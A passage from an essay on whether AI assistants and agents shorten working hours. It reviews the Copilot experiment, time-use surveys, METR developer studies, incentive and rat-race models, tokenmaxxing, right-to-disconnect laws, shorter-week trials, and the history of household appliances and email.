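An experiment with Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant inside Outlook, Word and the meeting software Teams, offers much closer evidence about individual workers. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, followed 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. A randomly chosen half got access, and the firms agreed not to change the groups for six months. Enthusiasts and people in a busy spell were therefore equally likely to be in either group, which removes selection bias. Workers with access didn't have to use the tool. Microsoft's activity logs recorded how long people spent on email, meetings and documents, but not what they wrote.

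The simplest comparison is between everyone who got the offer and everyone who did not, whether or not they used the tool. This intent-to-treat estimate keeps the benefit of the random draw, but people who ignored Copilot dilute it. To estimate the effect on actual users, economists scale it up:

$$\text{effect on users} = \frac{\text{effect of the offer}}{\text{share using it with the offer} - \text{share using it without}}.$$

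This works if the offer affects only people whose use it changes. Comparing users directly with non-users would reintroduce selection bias.

In the November 2025 version of the paper, Dillon and colleagues report results for the second half of the experiment, when workers had had time to learn Copilot. Among workers given access, the 80% who used it spent about two fewer hours a week on email, a cut of 17%. Collab365 Spaces' *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week* gives the intent-to-treat figure, which averages over everyone offered access, as 1.4 hours, or 12%. That is about 0.7 of the effect on users, rather than 0.8, which would fit if roughly one in ten workers without the offer got Copilot anyway.

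An earlier version, from May 2025, reported a larger saving of 3.6 hours. It counted people as users only if they had opened Copilot in more than half of the weeks. The offer had about the same effect, 1.3 hours, but the earlier version divided this by a much smaller share of people. That attributed any time saved by occasional users to regular users, so 3.6 hours is probably too high and two hours is the safer estimate.

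People did not fill the saved time with more email. The May version shows regular users replying to 13.8 conversations a week, compared with 14.1 without Copilot, a difference well within chance. Time in meetings and in Word did not change significantly either. The later version again finds no clear change in the number or kind of tasks people did. In the hours identity, the time per email fell and the number of emails did not change much, so the time rebound within email was close to zero. Dillon and colleagues suggest that there may be no demand for more email. They also note that workers can change how they handle their inboxes without asking anyone, whereas shorter meetings need everybody's agreement.

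Before the experiment, people also spent 2.2 hours a week on email outside their regular hours. Being offered Copilot cut this by 18 minutes, according to the May version of the paper. This is a counterexample to the idea that using AI at work always extends work into the evening.

The other three quarters of the saved email time fell inside the regular working day. Time spent in stretches of at least half an hour without email, which the researchers call concentration time, grew by almost an hour and a half a week, but the logs don't show what people did with it. The experiment also didn't measure total working hours, so everybody may have gone home at the usual time.

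The two-hour figure may also be slightly too high. The logs measured email time in sessions, which ended only after 15 minutes without a new email. Someone who opened an email every ten minutes for three hours would be recorded as spending three hours on email, even if the reading took half an hour. Copilot users bunched their email into fewer sessions, so some of the measured saving may come from better habits rather than faster reading and writing. Three of the four researchers work for Microsoft, whose marketing team recruited the firms. Random assignment makes it unlikely that either fact created the effect, but firms keen enough to sign up may have got more out of the tool than others would.

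### Free time at the desk

Suh and Oh, two economists at the Bank of Korea, surveyed a representative sample of 5,512 workers in May and June 2025. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), they found that 51.8% had used generative AI for their work and 37.4% had done so in the past week. Working time fell by an average of 3.8% for those recent users and 1.4% across all workers, including those who don't use generative AI.

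Survey respondents reported their total hours and the hours they actually worked, excluding breaks and idle time. They picked their main tasks from a list and said how AI had changed the time each one took. They also rated their current output on each task, with output before AI set at 100. If someone saved time and answered 100, they were doing the same work in fewer hours, while an answer above 100 meant they had used AI to produce more.

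Suh and Oh conclude that workers mainly take the time they save as leisure on the job. The correlation between time saved and increased output was 0.008, practically zero, although it should have been positive if people generally turned saved time into extra output. The share of time at work that users spent on leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points. They suggest this is because many employees have a fixed amount to deliver and earn nothing from further effort once it is done. The results on job satisfaction are consistent with their conclusion. A time saving of 10% was associated with a rise of about 0.4 points in satisfaction, on a scale from −5 to +5, compared with only 0.07 for a 10% rise in output.

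The evidence for "mainly" is weaker than it looks. In a 40-hour week, 1.3 points is about half an hour, while a 3.8% cut could be as much as an hour and a half, so leisure on the job accounts for perhaps a third of the saving. The rest may have gone into shorter days or other tasks. The near-zero correlation between time saved and change in output could also appear if people were guessing, because random errors in the two answers hide any real link between them. Some users may have been guessing, since 36.1% said their output had gone down. Learning a new tool can lower output, and many said they weren't used to it, but the result is surprising for more than a third of users. The average user could also have raised their output without affecting the correlation, provided that those who saved a lot of time gained no more than those who saved little.

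About half of the users reported almost no change in time, while a small group saved more than 20%, so few people saved close to the average of 3.8%. Less experienced workers saved more. The biggest savings, 11.8%, were in data analysis and problem-solving, which is also the kind of work agents do best.

The most recent American figures come from a quarterly survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the previous week, up from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024, according to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. Over roughly the same period, the share of all working hours that AI saved rose from 1.6% to 2.2%, which is 53 minutes in a 40-hour week.

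The average saving per user barely changed between 2024 and 2026, although agents spread in that time. If users work about as long as everyone else, dividing the overall saving by the share of users gives a saving of around 5.7% of their hours in 2024 and 5.6% in 2026, a little over two hours a week both times. All of the growth in the overall saving came from new users. The average could hide larger savings among experienced users if newcomers use AI only lightly. Still, it is odd that the average has not risen if agents are going to free most of the working week.

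A bigger problem with calling these hours free is that the survey measures time saved before any rebound. The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025) quotes the question, which asks how many additional hours a respondent would have needed last week to complete the same work without AI. Someone who works as long as ever but gets more done can therefore truthfully report hours saved. Suh and Oh's survey is more useful here because it asks about output separately. A Danish study of payroll records, which Dillon and colleagues cite, found no measurable effect of chatbots on hours.

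### How wrong people can be about their own time

All the survey figures assume that people can judge how long a task would have taken without AI, and a well-known experiment gives reason to doubt this. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had 16 experienced developers work through 246 tasks in software projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. For each task, METR chose at random whether they could use AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

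The slowdown finding is out of date. It comes from developers using tools from the first half of 2025 in large codebases they already knew very well. METR started a second experiment that August with 57 developers, ten of them from the first round, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took 18% less time with AI among the returning developers and 4% less among the new ones. Both estimates are too imprecise to exclude a small slowdown, with plausible ranges from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

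METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because the experiment missed the cases where AI helps most. Many developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Some developers said they no longer knew how to report the time a task took, since they worked on something else while the agent ran.

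These developers worked on another task while they waited for the agent, though they were paid by the hour and so had little reason to take a break.

The slowdown is no longer a reason for caution, but the misjudgement still is. Developers in the first trial misjudged work they had just finished by about 40 percentage points, far more than the reported savings of 4% or 5%. If office workers misjudged their time even a quarter as badly, and in the same direction, the true saving could be zero or negative. They may not, since writing an email is much easier to time than repairing a large program. This objection does not apply to the Copilot result, which comes from logs.

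In May, METR (2026) reported a survey of 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and founders, conducted between February and April 2026. Half of them regularly used Claude Code, so the survey is evidence about agents. The median respondent said AI made their tasks three times as fast, but median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. One of the value questions asked how long they would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI.

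Taken at face value, these answers suggest that agents *could* free a lot of time. A person whose work has become twice as valuable could produce the value of their old 40-hour week in 20 hours. At 1.4 times, it would take about 29. The gap between speed and value also supports the case. METR attributes it to people drifting towards less important tasks that AI has made easy, such as building an interactive dashboard for data that a researcher could have managed without. If much of the extra work is like this, people can drop it and lose very little.

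The reported gains are probably too high, though. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier misjudgement, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. Two of them had public work that METR could check, and it was confident that both were exaggerating. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and they may well be the most enthusiastic about AI. But even a gain of 1.2 times would allow the same output in 33 hours instead of 40, so agents could free time even if the reported gains are considerably exaggerated.

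### From an assistant to an agent

Copilot in 2023 and 2024 summarised email threads and drafted replies while the user was at the screen. An agent can work through the whole inbox while its user is elsewhere, so it should be able to save more of the time that email still takes. If an agent saved half of the 11.7 hours a week that people in the experiment spent on email before Copilot, it would free almost six hours, three times what Copilot did.

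But Copilot worked on tasks that other people had set. The number of emails you need to answer depends on who writes to you, and answering them faster does not create more. An agent can also build a tool that nobody had asked for, so the user decides how many tasks there are. This difference may explain much of the contrast with the Berkeley study, where work spread into lunch breaks and evenings. If so, agents should free time for insurance clerks and accounts departments, whose work comes from other people, and fill the time of founders and programmers who have a long list of ideas. Most people's jobs are closer to the clerk's. Nobody has yet run an experiment like Dillon's with agents, so this remains a prediction.

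The volume of email would also grow if everyone had an agent to write it. In the experiment, the typical worker had one close coworker with Copilot, so their inbox was filling up at the old rate. Dillon and colleagues checked whether the time saved shrank where more coworkers had access, and it did not. Being offered Copilot saved 1.4 hours in the half of the sample where more coworkers had it and 1.2 hours in the other half, a difference that could be due to chance. But even in the first half, only 37% of close coworkers had Copilot on average, and it wrote drafts one at a time. The experiment therefore did not test a company in which agents send seven-page instructions to the IT department.

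The leisure that Korean workers gained may not last either. The economists at the St. Louis Fed raise the possibility that people finish early without their employers knowing and take the saved time off at their desks. Some Claude users interviewed by Anthropic hid their time savings from managers in this way. Suh and Oh expect that companies could turn the saved time into output by changing incentives and redesigning jobs.

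Half an hour a week is six minutes a day, which few managers would notice or try to claim. As agents improve, they free more time, but workers find it harder to take that time unnoticed. A worker whose agents finish the day's work by two o'clock has hours to hide. The historical fall from 69 hours to 39 was an open reduction in the full-time week. For hidden leisure to become free time of that kind, employers have to know about the time saved and let workers keep it.

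## The case that employers and competition set the hours

An employer who learns that an agent has freed six hours of a worker's week can let them go home, pay them more, give them more to do or leave the next vacancy unfilled. On this view, the outcome depends mostly on bargaining power, targets and competition rather than on the tool. American and German offices have used much the same computers since 1985, but working hours fell far more in Germany. More part-time work explains some of the difference, but German unions also bargained for shorter weeks, such as the 35 hours that metalworkers won in the 1990s.

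### Salaries that come with a number of hours

Most salaried workers can't choose their hours as a freelancer can. *Labor, Leisure, and Law* (Kovvali and Masur, 2025) describes how an employer can offer a fixed salary for a required number of hours. The worker accepts if the offer as a whole beats the alternatives, even if they would value the last ten hours each week more as free time than for the pay those hours bring. Law firms hire young lawyers on these terms.

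The alternatives therefore matter a lot. Suppose each hour pays $w$, and the burden of working $h$ hours is $kh^2/2$. Left to choose, the worker stops at $h^* = w/k$. Now let the employer set the hours at the same hourly pay. If the worker's best alternative is worth a share $s$ of what they gained when they chose freely, the employer can push hours up to

$$h = h^*\left(1 + \sqrt{1 - s}\right).$$

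An employer can't push someone who would choose 40 hours beyond 40 if an equally good job is available ($s = 1$). If the best alternative is only 10% worse, the limit rises to about 53 hours, and if it is half as good, the limit is 68. The exact numbers depend on the assumed burden, but a small loss of bargaining power can add many hours because the first few unwanted hours are only slightly unpleasant.

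Agents could change this in both directions. They make each hour of work more valuable to the employer, while a worker on a fixed salary earns the same. If agents also make people easier to replace, $s$ falls. But someone unusually good at running agents may have several job offers and be able to insist on going home at five.

Kovvali and Masur add that employers rarely cut salaries openly because workers resent it, but can ask for more work at the same salary. With agents, employers can do this without lengthening the day. If a tool doubles a worker's speed and the employer doubles the quota, the employer gets all the time saved and the hours stay the same. The two law professors claim that a meaningful number of people work more than they would like, because many occupations offer only full-time work. Their argument doesn't depend on whether the typical American works too much.

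### Paying for results

Employers also pay for output through bonuses, commissions and promotions. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, give the standard model of such pay. A simple version of it shows what happens when a tool makes effort more productive. A worker who puts in effort $e$ produces

$$q = p\,e + \varepsilon,$$

where $p$ is output per unit of effort and $\varepsilon$ is noise, such as luck or measurement error, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The employer sees the output but not the effort, and pays a fixed salary $\alpha$ plus a share $\beta$ of output. Effort costs the worker $ce^2/2$. The worker also dislikes uncertain pay, and $r$ measures how much. To the worker, the job is worth

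$$\alpha + \beta p e - \frac{c e^2}{2} - \frac{r \beta^2 \sigma^2}{2},$$

which is expected pay minus the cost of effort and a deduction for risk. A little more effort brings in $\beta p$ and costs $ce$, so the worker chooses

$$e = \frac{\beta p}{c}.$$

A larger share makes people work harder, but it also exposes them to more risk, for which the employer has to compensate them. The salary $\alpha$ only moves money from one side to the other, so the best share is the one that maximises their joint gain, $pe - ce^2/2 - r\beta^2\sigma^2/2$. Putting in the worker's choice of effort gives

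$$\frac{\beta p^2}{c} - \frac{\beta^2 p^2}{2c} - \frac{r\beta^2\sigma^2}{2}.$$

At the maximum, raising $\beta$ slightly changes nothing, so $(1-\beta)\,p^2/c = r\beta\sigma^2$, and therefore

$$\beta = \frac{p^2}{p^2 + r c \sigma^2}.$$

When $p = 1$, these formulas reduce to an effort of $\beta/c$ and a share of $1/(1 + rc\sigma^2)$, which Georgiadis derives for students in *Module 4*.

| Case | $p$ | $c$ | $r\sigma^2$ | Share $\beta$ | Effort $e$ |
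|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Agent doubles output per unit of effort | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| No agent, better monitoring | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Agent doubles output, but effort is twice as costly | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Doubling $p$ more than triples effort. If the share stayed at 0.5, effort would only double, to 1.0. The rest of the increase comes from the employer, who now finds it worthwhile to offer a larger share. Better monitoring works through the share alone. It makes output a more reliable sign of effort, so the employer can tie more of the pay to it without exposing the worker to as much luck. In practice agents might make monitoring better or worse. They leave detailed logs, but a manager may no longer be able to tell how much of a finished report came from the employee. (Jiang and co-authors have tested the roles of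 monitoring and bargaining power on actual hours.)

Supervising agents can be exhausting. If it makes each unit of effort twice as tiring, most of the increase disappears, as the last row of the table shows.

In Georgiadis's version, the employer sets the salary $\alpha$ so that the worker is only just willing to take the job. Doubling $p$ raises the joint gain from 0.25 to 1.6, and all of the increase goes to the employer. Workers with better alternatives would get some of it through a higher $\alpha$. But that would not change how hard they work, because the model leaves out the income effect, so a richer worker puts in as much effort as a poorer one. Since the income effect is the main explanation for two centuries of shorter work weeks, the model is a poor guide to the long run. Holmstrom and Milgrom think it suits pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year. More effort in the model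 can also mean working faster rather than longer.

### The rat race

Employers can value long hours as a sign of how hard someone is inclined to work, even when the work done in those hours isn't valuable. Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor (1996), in *Rat Race Redux*, studied large law firms, where partners share the firm's income, so each wants the others to work very hard. Firms can't directly observe how hard a young lawyer, or associate, is inclined to work, so they look at how many hours the associate has billed to clients. Associates know this and bill more hours, and the economists conclude that associates work too many hours as a result.

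Suppose some associates would ideally work 45 hours a week and others 55, and all of them would work up to 20 extra hours a week to become a partner. Those who prefer 45 hours will work as many as 65, so the partners can't tell from a 60-hour week who prefers longer hours. Associates who prefer 55 can stand out only by working more than 65, over ten hours more than they want. With many kinds of associates instead of two, each group has to outwork the group that prefers slightly shorter hours, and nearly everyone works longer than they would like.

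One person cannot easily leave such a race. An associate who goes home at six looks less committed, whatever their reasons. In *Associates in the Trenches*, an unscientific survey by the ABA Journal, 84.2% of associates said they would accept lower pay for fewer billable hours. They could say so without taking a pay cut, though. A Los Angeles lawyer whose firm required 2,000 billable hours a year told the magazine that the firm's recruits mostly wanted top pay and engaging work.

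If the rat race keeps hours long, a faster tool won't shorten them. An agent may cut a contract review from ten hours to one, but the partners still need to find out who will work 65 hours, and the associate fills the other nine with something else. But agents might make hours less useful as a signal. When an agent can produce a convincing day's work overnight, firms learn less about an employee from a long time sheet and may look for another sign of commitment.

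Companies compete in much the same way. Kovvali and Masur point out that a service company that limits its staff's availability can lose clients to a rival that promises to answer at any hour. If the rival's team uses agents to return a draft the same evening, a company that wants to give its staff the time saved may still have to work just as fast.

### Targets for using AI

In early 2026 some technology companies began to treat token use as a sign of a good employee. According to ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026), Meta ran an internal competition that rewarded high token use, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said something was wrong if an engineer on $500,000 a year wasn't using $250,000 worth of tokens. "Tokenmaxxing" means using as many tokens as possible, whether or not the results are any good. Orosz (2026), in *The Pulse*, reported that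 developers at Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce were deliberately running up their token use to meet metrics that they treated as targets. At Amazon, some staff reportedly gave agents pointless tasks to climb KiroRank, a leaderboard an employee had built, and the company shut the leaderboard down in May.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's full model, in which people have several tasks, predicts this kind of waste. If workers can shift their attention freely and the employer can measure only one task, paying for that task draws attention away from the others. When an unmeasured task is essential, the best contract in their model is a fixed salary with no bonus, even if the employer can measure the other task perfectly. Employers can easily count tokens, but careful review of a colleague's code is hard to measure and takes longer when agents produce more code.

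It is less clear whether tokenmaxxing lengthens the working day. An associate gives up evenings to bill more hours, but anyone can raise their token count by leaving an agent running while they sleep, and the company pays for the tokens. Token counts are therefore a poor signal of commitment. An output target, such as one company's "2×" mandate for its staff, puts more pressure on hours because someone has to make sure the work gets finished.

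Employers soon turned against high token use, mainly because of the cost. Uber reportedly spent its annual budget for Claude Code within about four months. Constantin's *Tokenminimizing* (2026) reports that by June, Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping employees' use. In its October guidance, described in Tech Times UK's *Amazon Warns Engineers Against 'Tokenmaxxing' as AI Usage Targets Risk Backfiring* (2026), Amazon calls usage figures "deeply flawed" as measures of performance and tells engineers that work that does not benefit from AI is "a finding, not a failing". This makes pointless use less likely but does not directly affect hours. If a company caps tokens and keeps its delivery dates, employees may have to do the remaining work by hand.

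Ingham (2026), in *AI has cut daily working time*, reports that 87% of UK directors surveyed by monday.com, which sells work-management software, consider staff's AI prompting in appraisals. But 43% also said AI had shortened the working day, so pressure to use AI and shorter days can go together, at least according to directors.

Hubstaff, which sells time-tracking software, commissioned a poll of 1,068 full-time American workers in computer-based jobs in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use* (2026) reports that 46% of AI users said their employers expected them to handle more since they had started using AI, and only 5% reported a decrease. The most commonly reported use of the time saved, though, was finishing earlier (39%), ahead of doing additional tasks (26%).

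These answers are compatible, since someone who saves four hours and gets two hours of extra work can still leave early. But they count against the stronger claim that employers take all the saved time. Hubstaff's chief executive complained that most organisations weren't turning the saved time into capacity, though his company presumably has a commercial interest in helping them do so. The poll is unweighted and relies on workers' own accounts, so it can't establish that AI caused the higher expectations.

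### Gains taken as fewer jobs

Suppose ten people produce a company's reports in 40 hours a week each, and agents raise output per hour by 25%. If the company needs no more reports, it can give everyone a 32-hour week or keep eight people on 40 hours. The total working time is the same, but recruitment, training and, in the United States, health insurance cost roughly the same per person however long they work. Keeping eight people is therefore usually cheaper, and the company is likely to do so unless somebody bargains for the shorter week.

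There are signs that companies are taking this route by hiring less. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that the American economy has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million its pre-pandemic trend would predict. The researchers attribute the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs. If companies had filled those jobs and divided the same total hours among more workers, a 40-hour week would have become about 38.2 hours. If AI explains the whole gap, those 1.8 hours a week are the free time that people with jobs would have gained.

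AI agents probably don't explain the fall in white-collar employment. It has been falling since April 2023, before agents spread, so they can't have started the decline. The researchers also mention higher interest rates and the unwinding of heavy hiring during the pandemic. Entry-level vacancies more strongly suggest that AI has had an effect. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while in the wider economy it hardly changed. But those industries may also be the ones that hired too many people in 2021.

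If agents reduce vacancies, they could also lengthen the hours of people who already have jobs, including those who have never used an agent. Gene Sperling, a former economic adviser to three presidents, argues in an essay quoted by Irwin and Brown that tight job markets give workers options and let them demand better conditions. Those options get worse when hiring slows. In the earlier example, a job offer that is 10% worse lets an employer ask for 53 hours instead of 40.

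### Do institutional remedies work?

If institutions decide what happens to saved time, changing those institutions should change working hours. A right to disconnect targets after-hours work most directly. Since 2017, France has required companies with at least 50 employees to negotiate how the right will apply or write their own policy, but the law doesn't set an hour when messages must stop. In August 2024, Australia gave employees of larger companies the right to ignore work contact outside their working hours, unless refusing is unreasonable, and it extended the right to small companies a year later.

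There is little good evidence that either law has shortened total hours. In September, two years after the Australian law took effect, Unions NSW's *AI fails to reduce workloads as unpaid overtime becomes further entrenched* (2026) reported that AI had not reduced workloads for more than three quarters of Australian workers. One in eight said their unpaid overtime had increased since their workplace introduced AI. Unions NSW campaigns for workers, and its figures don't show what would have happened without the law. But they are consistent with an obvious weakness of this remedy, which is that a worker who ignores messages in the evening may find the same tasks waiting in the morning.

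Agents weaken it further, because both laws were written to deal with managers who send emails at night. A developer who starts a prompt at ten in the evening has no message to refuse. It is unclear whether an agent's notification that it needs approval counts as contact from the employer.

Trials of a shorter week have had better results. In a British trial in the second half of 2022, 61 companies with about 2,900 workers cut hours without cutting pay. Average weekly hours fell from 38 to 34, revenue held up, and 56 of the companies kept the arrangement when the trial ended. The trial had no comparison group, but a later study compared 141 organisations in six countries with 12 companies that kept their normal hours. Burnout fell and job satisfaction rose where the week got shorter.

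All the companies in these trials volunteered, so they were probably the ones where a shorter week was easiest. An employer in a price war would be less likely to sign up. But the trials show that some companies can shorten the week without losing output, and they suggest why individual workers find it hard to cut their own hours. When everyone finishes the week on Thursday, nobody looks uncommitted, and the team can cancel a meeting that no single member could skip. This removes the pressure to work longer than colleagues, but companies still have to compete with each other.

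Unions can coordinate a whole industry, and Kovvali and Masur argue that unions also change whose preferences count. Individual bargaining tends to reflect the preferences of workers who are about to join or leave, who may be younger and care more about money, while a union's vote reflects those of the worker in the middle. *Einigung bei Eisenbahn-KV* (APA-OTS, 2026) reports that the Austrian union vida and the railway employers agreed in November 2026 on a 38.5-hour week for all 55,000 railway workers from September 2027. The deal, which aligns the industry's 98 companies, is evidence that unions can still win time, but not that they have won it in exchange for AI.

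Recent agreements about technology mostly trade things other than shorter hours. The Irish Times' *Government wants to use pay deal to drive digital transformation* (2026) covers a €5 billion Irish public-sector pay deal that gives the government a way to push digital change and brings new rosters, some of them over seven days. MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal* describes the American health-care company's agreement with its unions to include workers in decisions about AI. Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026) reports that two unions have brought AI clauses into contract talks, but it also describes an arbitration ruling that shows employers resisting. None of these cases exchanges AI gains for shorter hours, so that remedy remains largely untested.

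### People without a boss

People also overwork with agents when no employer is involved, as Ronacher and the sleepless founders did. This suggests that the tool matters more than this view allows.

On this account, the self-employed have the strongest incentives of all because they keep everything they produce, which in the model means $\beta = 1$. With $c = 1$, doubling $p$ raises their effort from 1 to 2, compared with 1.6 for the employee. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite fast-food chains, where an independent franchisee keeps at least 90% of sales while the manager of a nearly identical company-owned restaurant typically gets no explicit incentive pay. One would expect a founder to work long nights with five agents, since the founder owns the result and has rivals with the same tools.

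Freelancers can also lose their time savings to competition, even though they have no employer. Suppose a translator does eight jobs a week at $150 each, and an agent halves the time per job. At the old price, the translator could earn the same $1,200 in half the time. But if other translators also have agents and their bids push the price down to $75, each translator needs sixteen jobs a week to earn $1,200. Those sixteen jobs take as long as eight did before, so the whole gain goes to clients through lower prices.

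This reply doesn't work as well for volunteers. Some people write free software to build a reputation that will help them get a job, which is a kind of rat race, but many simply enjoy it. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for this by assuming that people like to work up to some limit and need pay only beyond it. If agents make work more enjoyable and raise that limit, hours rise without any pay, targets or rivals, and the tool is the cause. Under a four-day week, Sims, the engineer who loses his weekends to side projects, would have a third day to work on them.

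## What household appliances, email and smartphones did to working time

Housework shows how tools can affect working hours when no employer pays for the work, sets its schedule or promotes people for doing more of it. Between 1920 and 1960, most American homes acquired machines for the most laborious housework. Email and smartphones later made it much quicker to reach a colleague. Critics have argued that appliances, email and smartphones all made more work than they saved, and people now use this argument to warn about AI agents. The evidence for it is fairly good on stress and the pace of work but much weaker on hours.

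### Washing machines and rising standards

The sociologist Joann Vanek made the claim about appliances famous in 1974 with *Time Spent in Housework*, published in Scientific American. She found that women with jobs did less housework than their mothers and grandmothers had about 50 years earlier, but women outside the labour force did just as much. Ruth Schwartz Cowan's history *More Work for Mother* (1985, first published in 1983) gave the best-known explanation. The new machines mainly replaced work that men, children and servants had done, and middle-class women struggled to keep up with rising standards of cleanliness.

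Cowan reports in a shorter article, Invention & Technology's *Less Work For Mother?*, that the average American housewife did 50 to 60 hours of unpaid work a week in the early twentieth century and still did as much half a century later. In the 1920s many households, including some very poor ones, paid a laundress or sent their washing to a commercial laundry. A family paid for an electric washer only once, and a housewife's labour was free, so families bought the machine and did the washing at home again. They also began to wash more. Men gave up removable collars and cuffs, so the whole shirt needed washing. Housewives changed both sheets every week instead of one, and teenagers changed their underwear every day. By the 1980s a housewife washed roughly ten times as much, by weight, as her mother had. Yet the average time spent on laundry rose only slightly, from 5.8 hours a week in 1925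 to 6.2 in 1964.

In the hours identity, ten times the laundry in 7% more time means that the time per kilogram fell by about 89%. The time rebound comes to 108%, so the extra washing used up slightly more time than the machines saved. (The weights and the hours refer to different years, which makes this a rough figure.)

But laundresses had previously done some of that washing, and the figures for housewives leave out their hours. The total time spent on laundry could therefore have fallen a lot while housewives' own time stayed the same. Agents can move work between people in the same way. When a product manager builds a prototype that would once have gone to an engineer, the manager's day gets longer and the engineer's may get shorter.

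The vacuum cleaner arrived as household servants were becoming scarcer. Between 1910 and 1920 the number of servants fell from 1.85 million to 1.41 million while the number of households grew, so the ratio dropped from one servant for every 11 households to one for every 17. A housewife who lost her maid and bought a vacuum cleaner did more housework than before, but she might have done even more without the machine. In poorer families, which had never had a maid, homes got bigger and carpets got cleaner as vacuum cleaners spread.

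Cars added travel to household work. Once customers could drive, shops stopped delivering and doctors stopped making house calls, which saved them time by shifting the travel to their customers. Cowan quotes an estimate from 1974 that women spent about one full working day a week on the road and in stores, compared with less than two hours in the 1920s.

Cowan also distinguishes the energy housework takes from the time it takes. Washing machines and running water made housework much less exhausting, even where hours stayed the same. Wives with full-time jobs still did about 35 hours of housework a week, which they could hardly have managed with a scrubboard. Cowan argues that most of them took jobs because they needed the money, and that the machines only made the double load bearable. A tool that lightens one kind of work can lengthen a person's total working hours by leaving them the strength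 for another.

Some technologies did remove housework outright. Before vaccines and antibiotics, a child with measles might need a month of care in bed, and pneumonia could mean six months of bed rest. Preventing or curing these illnesses did not create demand for more nursing, so the time saved was not used up by more of the same work.

### What the diaries say now

Vanek's claim about hours has not held up well. It relied on published tables from week-long diaries that American homemakers kept for the Department of Agriculture between 1924 and 1932. For *Housework now takes much less time*, Gershuny and Harms (2016) recovered many of the original diaries from the National Archives and compared them with later ones. Over 85 years, the time rural women spent cooking and cleaning fell continually, though more time on childcare and shopping offset part of the decline.

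The two researchers also traced more than 93% of the diarists in the census, so they could separate changes in behaviour from changes in who the women were. Smaller families and more paid jobs explained only a minority of the shifts. Most came from women in similar circumstances using their time differently, partly because of labour-saving technology. Other causes could range from ready-made food to lower standards.

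Vanek's best-known result covers only housewives, so it may also reflect selection bias. Suppose four housewives do 40, 50, 60 and 70 hours of housework a week, an average of 55. If the two with the least housework take jobs, the average among the remaining housewives rises to 65. If machines then cut everyone's housework by 15%, that average falls back to about 55 and seems not to have changed, even though every woman does less housework. This may not be what happened, but it shows why a constant average for housewives is weak evidence that appliances saved no time.

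The economist Valerie Ramey (2009) used historical diary studies to estimate hours of housework and childcare for the whole population. Women of prime working age did only about six fewer hours a week in 1965 than in 1900, even though most of the machines arrived in those decades. By 2005 they did another twelve fewer. Part of the work moved to men of the same age group, who did thirteen more hours a week in 2005 than in 1900, and the average across the entire population rose slightly.

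The causes Cowan identified, rising standards and tasks that moved back into the home, therefore used up much of the time saved, but for women in general they did not use up all of it. It is still unclear how much of the decline in housework is due to any one machine. A review of studies by the Center for Global Development, most of them from poorer countries, found no rigorous evidence on how much time washing machines or dishwashers save. Daminger, who looked into the question because of the excitement about AI tools, found in *Housewives rescued from washing-day drudgery* that academics still disagree about whether modern appliances save time at all.

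### Email and the feeling of overload

Email differs from a washing machine in that other people decide how much of it there is. In *E-mail as a Source and Symbol of Stress*, Barley, Meyerson and Grodal (2011) used quantitative and qualitative data and found that the more time people spent on email, the more overloaded they felt. They found no evidence that working time explained this link, although a popular explanation for email stress is that it lengthens the working day, for instance because people answer messages from home.

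Their test concerns mediation, which means that one thing affects another by way of a third. Let $a$ be the extra working hours that go with an extra hour of email, and $b$ the extra overload that goes with each additional working hour when time on email stays the same. The part of the connection that runs through working hours is

$$a \times b.$$

This product is zero if either factor is zero, so email might lengthen the day ($a > 0$) even though the longer day doesn't make people feel overloaded ($b = 0$). The finding counts against a common explanation of stress, but it can't show whether email added hours.

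People who processed more email also felt better able to cope, which is hard to explain if the volume itself is the problem. Barley and co-authors concluded that email had become a cultural symbol of overload, partly because of the norms around it, and that it distracted people from other sources of overload in their work. Someone who blames the inbox may not notice how much of the week goes into meetings. Similarly, a tired engineer could blame five agents for exhaustion caused by an impossible deadline.

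Stress may also limit how much email people handle. In a survey of 504 full-time workers in the United States, *E-mail load, workload stress and desired e-mail load* found that people with more email reported more stress, that stressed people wanted less email, and that people who wanted less email had less. The idea is that email load regulates itself, because overload eventually makes people cut back. But these are correlations, and a busy job can produce both stress and email.

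### Five days without email

Experiments are better at showing what email itself does. In *A Pace Not Dictated by Electrons*, Mark, Voida and Cardello (2012) cut 13 volunteers at an American research organisation off from new email for five working days, after at least three days of normal use. An Outlook rule filed incoming messages out of sight, and participants agreed not to send work email, though they could still read old messages. Software logged every switch between computer windows, and a researcher followed each person for one day with email and one without.

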